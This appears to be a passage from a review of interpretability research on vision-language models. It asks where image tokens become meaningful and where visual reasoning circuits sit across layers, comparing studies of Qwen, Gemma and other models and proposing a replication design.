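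If the main cause is the difference between information that can be read from the model and information the model uses, the probe and the category edit will give different depths at the image tokens even with everything else fixed. If the main cause is position, each test will give a different depth for each of the three groups of tokens, but depths within a group will be roughly the same across tests. The two lenses should be compared only at the image tokens, where Krojer and Neo used them, because any difference in depth that remains there must come from the lenses' reference vectors.

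To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would keep the pictures the same and ask about kind, colour and location in turn, with and without a list of answers. Isolating the effect of architecture is harder because Qwen and InternVL differ in too many other ways. Researchers would need two copies of one model with the same encoder, language model and training data, one with DeepStack and one without. If the copy with DeepStack consistently used the category several layers later, the design would be responsible. If the two copies matched, the gap that Steinberg and Gal found between model families would need another explanation, such as training data or the pictures they used.

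## Whether visual reasoning circuits sit at the boundary and stay in place

Zhou proposes that one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B both turns appearance into meaning and holds the reasoning circuits. If that were true of vision-language models in general, finding the boundary would also show researchers where a model counts, compares and combines what is in a picture. But the boundary and the circuits could lie at different depths.

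Suppose a user asks, "Are there more dogs than cats on the sofa?" There are three possibilities:

- The circuits lie at the boundary. The layers that turn patches into "dog" and "cat" also compare the two numbers.
- The circuits lie after the boundary. The comparison starts only once the categories exist.
- The circuits are spread across depth. Some components pick out the animals in early layers, others carry that information to the question's positions, and others choose the answer near the end.

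Whether a circuit "stays in place" depends on what changes. A circuit is stable across inputs if the same components work for new pictures and reworded questions, and across tasks if the same layers serve counting, comparing and locating. It is stable across training if further training doesn't move it, and across models if it recurs at a similar relative depth in different VLMs. Zhou calls a circuit "stable" if it responds predictably to intervention. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), which covers text-only models, uses "stability circuits" for blocks in the first 10–25% of layers, where the size of the change from one layer to the next levels off.

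### Circuits for the same task in pictures and in text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote each of five tasks in two versions, one with a picture and one with text containing the same information. For counting, the model received either a picture of objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", and had to count the objects of one kind. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the colour of an object in a row, facts about famous people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

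Each prompt has three parts: the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the question, and the last position, where the model produces its answer. A component is one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at one position.

1. The researchers pair each prompt with another that has a different answer, and record every component's activation on both, a and a′.

2. They estimate how much replacing a with a′ would change the model's preference between the two answers. Testing every component separately would take too long, so they use gradients, averaged over five points between the two inputs:

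   importance = |(a′ − a) × average gradient|

3. They keep the highest-scoring components, replace all the others with their values from the second prompt, and compute

   faithfulness = (D circuit − D none) / (D full − D none)

D is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer. "Full" means the intact model, and "none" means no component keeps its original value. If D is 5 for "full", −3 for "none" and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 0.85.

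4. The smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.8 counts as the circuit.

The circuits contained 7% of the components on average for text and 15% for pictures, which occupy more positions. The researchers identified the circuits using three-quarters of the prompts and measured faithfulness on the rest, where every visual circuit scored above 0.8. This is evidence that the circuits are stable across inputs, but only inputs that follow a task's fixed template, in which each position always holds the same type of token. The test doesn't show whether the circuits would also work on reworded prompts.

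To compare the text and picture circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components the circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. They rescaled this so that 0% is the overlap between random circuits of the same size and 100% is a perfect match. Overlap was almost 0% in the data part, 12% in the question part and 38% at the last position. The low overlap in the question part is the most surprising, because the words there are nearly the same in both versions.

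The researchers then swapped parts between the text and picture circuits. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the question parts or the last-position parts in either direction, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped the data parts. The data comparison is rougher than the other two because individual words don't correspond to individual patches, so the researchers had to treat the swapped components as active at every data position.

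Different components can therefore do the same work. This complicates any claim about whether a circuit is stable, because a model could carry out the same computation on two inputs using largely different components. A researcher who looked only for the same heads or features would conclude that the circuit had disappeared.

### Back-patching and meaning that forms too late

The data parts of the circuits differed most, so Nikankin and colleagues compared image tokens with the matching text tokens at each layer. Similarity grew slowly with depth and became high only after the question positions had taken in most of the image information. The model might do better if the later, more text-like image vectors were available in earlier layers.

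They tested this with back-patching. They ran the model once, recorded the image vectors at a late layer, and then ran it again with those vectors inserted at an earlier layer, so that the question's positions could draw on them in later layers. They tried many pairs of layers, in windows of one, three or five, and reported the best setting for each model and task. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

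The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on famous people and landmarks to 17.8 for Pixtral on the mood of a scene. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching also raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma.

As with probes, reporting only the best of many settings can overstate the result. The inserted vectors also pass through some layers twice, so the extra computation might help by itself. To test this, the researchers back-patched the text prompts in the same way, and accuracy improved less on text than on pictures in about 79% of cases. But the text versions often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 67.6% of the picture ones. Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy for all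 but one combination of model and task, which is stronger evidence that extra computation isn't enough by itself.

It is also unclear how late in the network the useful vectors occur. The stated method moves vectors from the second half of the network to the first half, but the best settings listed for Qwen2-VL include moves from layer 20 to layer 15 and from layer 11 to layer 7. These settings can't both fit the stated method, because layer 15 would have to be in the first half and layer 11 in the second. For two of the five tasks, the best source in that model was layer 11, which is not late. The best layers varied by task in the other two models as well.

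If Nikankin and colleagues are right, the image tokens come to resemble text only after the flow of information from them to the question tokens has mostly stopped. A boundary defined by when image tokens resemble text would then come after part of the reasoning circuit, so the circuit would be neither at the boundary nor entirely after it. The models also answer many questions correctly without back-patching. Qwen2-VL got 70.9% of the picture-counting questions right this way, so the earlier image vectors must already carry usable information. A text-like form seems to make that information easier to use, but the model can reason without that form.

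Shanbhag and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with this. In Qwen2-VL-2B, as in PaliGemma, inserting early image vectors (from layers 2–4) near the output (at layers 25–27) hardly changed the predictions. The divergence was 0.01, compared with 11.36 for text vectors. The same objection applies, because the image information needed to answer the question may already have moved into the question's vectors by those later layers. Back-patching changes the image vectors while this information is still moving, so it better tests whether later processing improves them.

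*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) narrows down where that processing matters. It replaces the computed updates to image tokens with a fixed average, across a range of layers that grows inward from either end of the network. Accuracy drops little while the range covers only early or only late layers, but falls sharply once the range reaches the intermediate layers.

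### Counting, locating and reading at different layers

*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on stability across tasks. The experiment uses pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. It replaces one picture's image tokens with the other's at a single layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measures how often the answer changes.

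For counting, the effect peaked around layer 12, where 87.4% of answers changed. For locating an object it peaked at layer 18 (100%), and for reading text at layer 22 (92.8%). Other layers contributed very little to these three tasks. For recognising an object, the effect peaked in the early layers, but almost every layer had some influence.

A lasting swap at layer 0 should change the answer at least as often as one at layer 12, because swapping at layer 0 amounts to showing the model the other picture. The narrow peaks make sense only if the swap affects just the chosen layer and the original image vectors return afterward. In that case, a peak shows where the rest of the model takes in a certain kind of information. It doesn't show where that information entered the image tokens or where the model does the counting.

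Li, Li and Zhou (2026) repeated the swaps on the same model in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* They divided its layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27) thirds. They report that recognition depends mainly on the early third, and that reading, locating and counting depend on the early and middle thirds. The previously reported peak for reading, at layer 22, falls in the late third. Since the model and the basic method were the same, the choice of pictures alone may move a function from one third to another.

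Swapping can't locate reasoning, because no particular input tokens contain it. Li, Li and Zhou instead skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Skipping late layers caused the most errors, so they place reasoning in the last third of the layers. They warn that the boundaries between thirds are only approximate.

The result is weak evidence about visual reasoning because the problems had no pictures. Late layers also help produce the next word, so skipping them could cause errors even on questions that require no reasoning. The listed settings limit each answer to 128 new tokens, which would cut off many worked solutions to competition problems.

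### Reinforcement learning and stability across training

Li, Li and Zhou mainly studied what reinforcement learning (RL), here training that rewards correct answers, changes in a VLM. For each of three published training recipes, they compared a version of the model from before RL with one from after it. In all three, the words of the model's written reasoning attended more to the image after RL, mostly in the middle and late layers.

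When a model writes out its reasoning, every new token passes through all the layers and can draw on the image again. Perception can therefore come before reasoning within one pass, but this order can't hold over a whole written answer.

The researchers then built hybrids by copying some thirds of the RL model's layers into the pre-RL model. They conclude that the improvements are in the middle and late layers, but their scores don't distinguish the late layers from the early ones. Copying the middle and late thirds changed text mathematics scores by +3, +1 and +4 points in the three recipes. Copying the early and middle thirds changed them by 0, +4 and +3.

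A second experiment repeated the RL training with one third of the layers frozen. In the table below, "Vision" is the share of questions the model answers correctly with the picture but not with a black image. "Vision to reasoning" is the share it answers correctly both with the picture and with a written description in its place. "Reasoning" is accuracy on text mathematics.

| Model | Vision | Vision to reasoning | Reasoning |
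|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| After RL | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL with early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL with middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL with late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

In the table, reasoning still reaches 34 with the late third of the layers frozen, the same as after ordinary RL, and vision to reasoning keeps six of the eight points it gained. These results contradict Li, Li and Zhou's conclusion that freezing the late third removes the gains from RL. The largest loss is in vision when the middle third is frozen.

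All these scores are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per test. A score of 34 would then have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so most of the differences between scores are too small to show where the circuits are.

The study also doesn't show whether the regions move during training, because the researchers ran the swapping and skipping tests only on the original model, before either stage of further training. All three recipes start from Qwen models, so the results may not apply to other model families.

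### A visual-read interface at layers 20 to 22

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, looked for a transition in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decide where to add a loop that repeats one layer several times. The loop was meant to let the model refine its representation of the question while still drawing on the image. It had to start where the question's token positions already held much of the visual information but the image tokens could still affect the answer.

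To measure that influence, they used pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. They swapped the image vectors at layer l in both directions and averaged the fall in the model's preference for its original answer:

m(l) = ½ (fall on picture 1 + fall on picture 2)

influence(l) = m(l) / m(0)

Suppose the model prefers "dog" to "cat" by 4 on one picture and "cat" to "dog" by 5 on the other. A swap at layer 0 turns each picture into the other, so the first preference falls from 4 to −5, the second falls from 5 to −4, and m(0) is 9. If a swap at a later layer lowers the preferences only to 2 and 3, m is 2 and the influence is 2/9, or 0.22. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first sustained decline in influence came after layer 20.

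They also tested whether the vectors at the question's positions were sufficient for answering. Partway through the network, they discarded the image vectors and everything else computed from the picture, keeping only the question's vectors for the remaining layers to use. In a first test at an intermediate layer of the unmodified model, accuracy was 75.9% with all the vectors and 75.4% with only the question's. When the question had passed through the earlier layers without the picture, accuracy was 35.6%, even if the researchers attached raw visual features afterwards. By the intermediate layer, the question's positions held nearly all the visual information that these questions required.

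Sufficiency rises with depth while influence eventually falls, and both are high around layer 20. Park and colleagues call layers 20 to 22 a visual-read interface.

To validate it, they trained the looped model with the boundary at nearby layers. On V*, a set of 191 questions about high-resolution pictures, the model answered 153 correctly (80.10%) with the boundary at layer 20 and 150 (78.53%) with it at layer 22. In both cases, replacing the loop's output with the output from an example with a different answer cut accuracy by about 66 points, so the trained models depended on the loop's output.

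The results at the two neighbouring layers differ by three questions, which supports a region rather than an exact layer. But their similarity doesn't show that a distant layer would do worse, and each figure comes from a single training run. The main evidence for choosing layer 20 is therefore the influence and sufficiency tests.

The interface also depends on the task. When Park and colleagues had the model answer from the question's positions after layer 21, without repeating the layer, it scored 75.4% on V*, close to the ordinary model's 79.6%. On MMVP, which contains pairs of similar-looking pictures, it answered both questions correctly for 22.7% of pairs, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model apparently still takes in image information after layer 21 for these finer distinctions.

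The looped model also needs access to the image during its repetitions. A version trained without that access scored 12.0 points lower on V* and 34.7 points lower on MMVP pairs.

The interface is where information moves from the image to the question. The tests don't distinguish a category such as "dog" from a visual property such as "brown", so they don't locate a boundary between appearance and meaning. They don't locate the model's own reasoning circuits either, because the researchers added and trained the loop themselves.

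### Differences between models

Park and colleagues applied their influence test to four other models and placed the boundary at layer 21 in Gemma-3-4B, 25 in Gemma-3-12B, 32 in Gemma-4-12B and 35 in InternVL3-9B. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, so its boundary has a relative depth of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Layer 21 is close to the depth at which Yang and colleagues began to find features that join pictures and words in the same Gemma model. This agreement is less convincing because the model was not good at the task. Without the loop, it answered only 36.1% of the questions correctly, about as many as Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered without the picture. Replacing the loop's output lowered its accuracy by only 7.3 points.

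The positions that carry visual information also vary between models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines cases where a picture contradicts what a model learned in training. Replacing the vectors at every position often shifted the answer from what the picture showed to what the model had learned. In the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, replacing the image tokens alone produced 97–101% of that effect. In Qwen2-VL it produced only 70%, probably because some of the visual information had moved to the text positions. The share was 100% in all three larger versions tested, so scale may matter as well as architecture.

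Video models offer weak evidence that visual reasoning circuits sit in late layers. In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to video tokens and found that object and action names became readable mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Working on a few layers at a time, they then amplified attention heads that draw on many frames and tested how well the models understood events over time.

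With 16 frames, amplification in layers 20–25 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 73.6% to 76.0%. With 32 frames, the gain was only 0.8 points. A LLaVA-OneVision model trained on video improved most with amplification in layers 25–30, from 72.2% to 73.0% with 16 frames. The version trained on images got worse with amplification in either range. The useful depth for this intervention therefore varies even between two versions of the same model.

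### Which location the evidence favours

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in four of these studies, so its results can be compared without differences between models getting in the way.

| Study | What the test measures | Layers, out of 28 | Relative depth (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* | where image swaps change counting | 12 | 0.43 |
| *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* | where image swaps change object location | 18 | 0.64 |
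| Park and colleagues | last layer before the image's influence declines | 20 | 0.71 |
| *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* | where image swaps change reading | 22 | 0.79 |
| Li, Li and Zhou | where skipping a layer harms text mathematics most | 19–27 | 0.68–0.96 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | where amplified heads help most with video | 20–25 | 0.71–0.89 |

The evidence favours circuits spread across depth. The model uses information about number, location and text at layers up to ten apart, and the circuits Nikankin and colleagues found in other models include components at the image, the question and the last position. Even so, image information generally reaches the question before the model selects an answer, and the middle layers do more of the necessary processing of image tokens than the first or last layers.

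Some evidence supports the claim that circuits lie after the boundary, if this means only that the last steps towards an answer happen late. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that reasoning starts only after meaning has formed. The main evidence for late reasoning comes from text-only mathematics, and back-patching suggests that models reason with image vectors that have not yet become fully text-like.

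The claim that the circuits lie at the boundary has the least support. Testing it requires measuring the boundary and the circuits separately in the same model, and none of these studies does both. Zhou also locates the circuit inconsistently, in layers 16–20 in an appendix and in layer 21 elsewhere.

These conclusions are better supported for the movement of visual information than for reasoning, because most tests detect where a model takes in a number or a word from the picture. Few isolate the step where it compares two numbers or combines two relations.

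### A replication that could establish a stable location

A convincing replication would need a range of layers chosen before the experiment, such as relative depths of 0.65 to 0.80. It would also need several reasoning tasks, such as comparing two counts or combining two spatial relations. Each task would need a control question about the same picture that requires only recognising the objects.

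Researchers would find the circuits using half of the pictures and test them on the other half, including with reworded questions. They would repeat the search before and after RL, across several training runs, and in at least two other model families. The location would be stable if disabling the circuit's components inside the chosen range consistently hurt performance on the reasoning questions more than on the controls, and disabling the same number of its components outside that range did not.

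Testing whether the circuits' location depends on the boundary would require moving the boundary. Kravets and colleagues have shown that an extra term in the connector's training can make image tokens match text features from the first layers onwards. Researchers could train two copies of one VLM, one with that term and one without, and search for the reasoning circuits in both. If the circuits also moved to earlier layers, their location would depend on when image tokens become text-like. If they stayed in place, something else would have to determine their depth, such as the layers where information passes from the image tokens to the question tokens.
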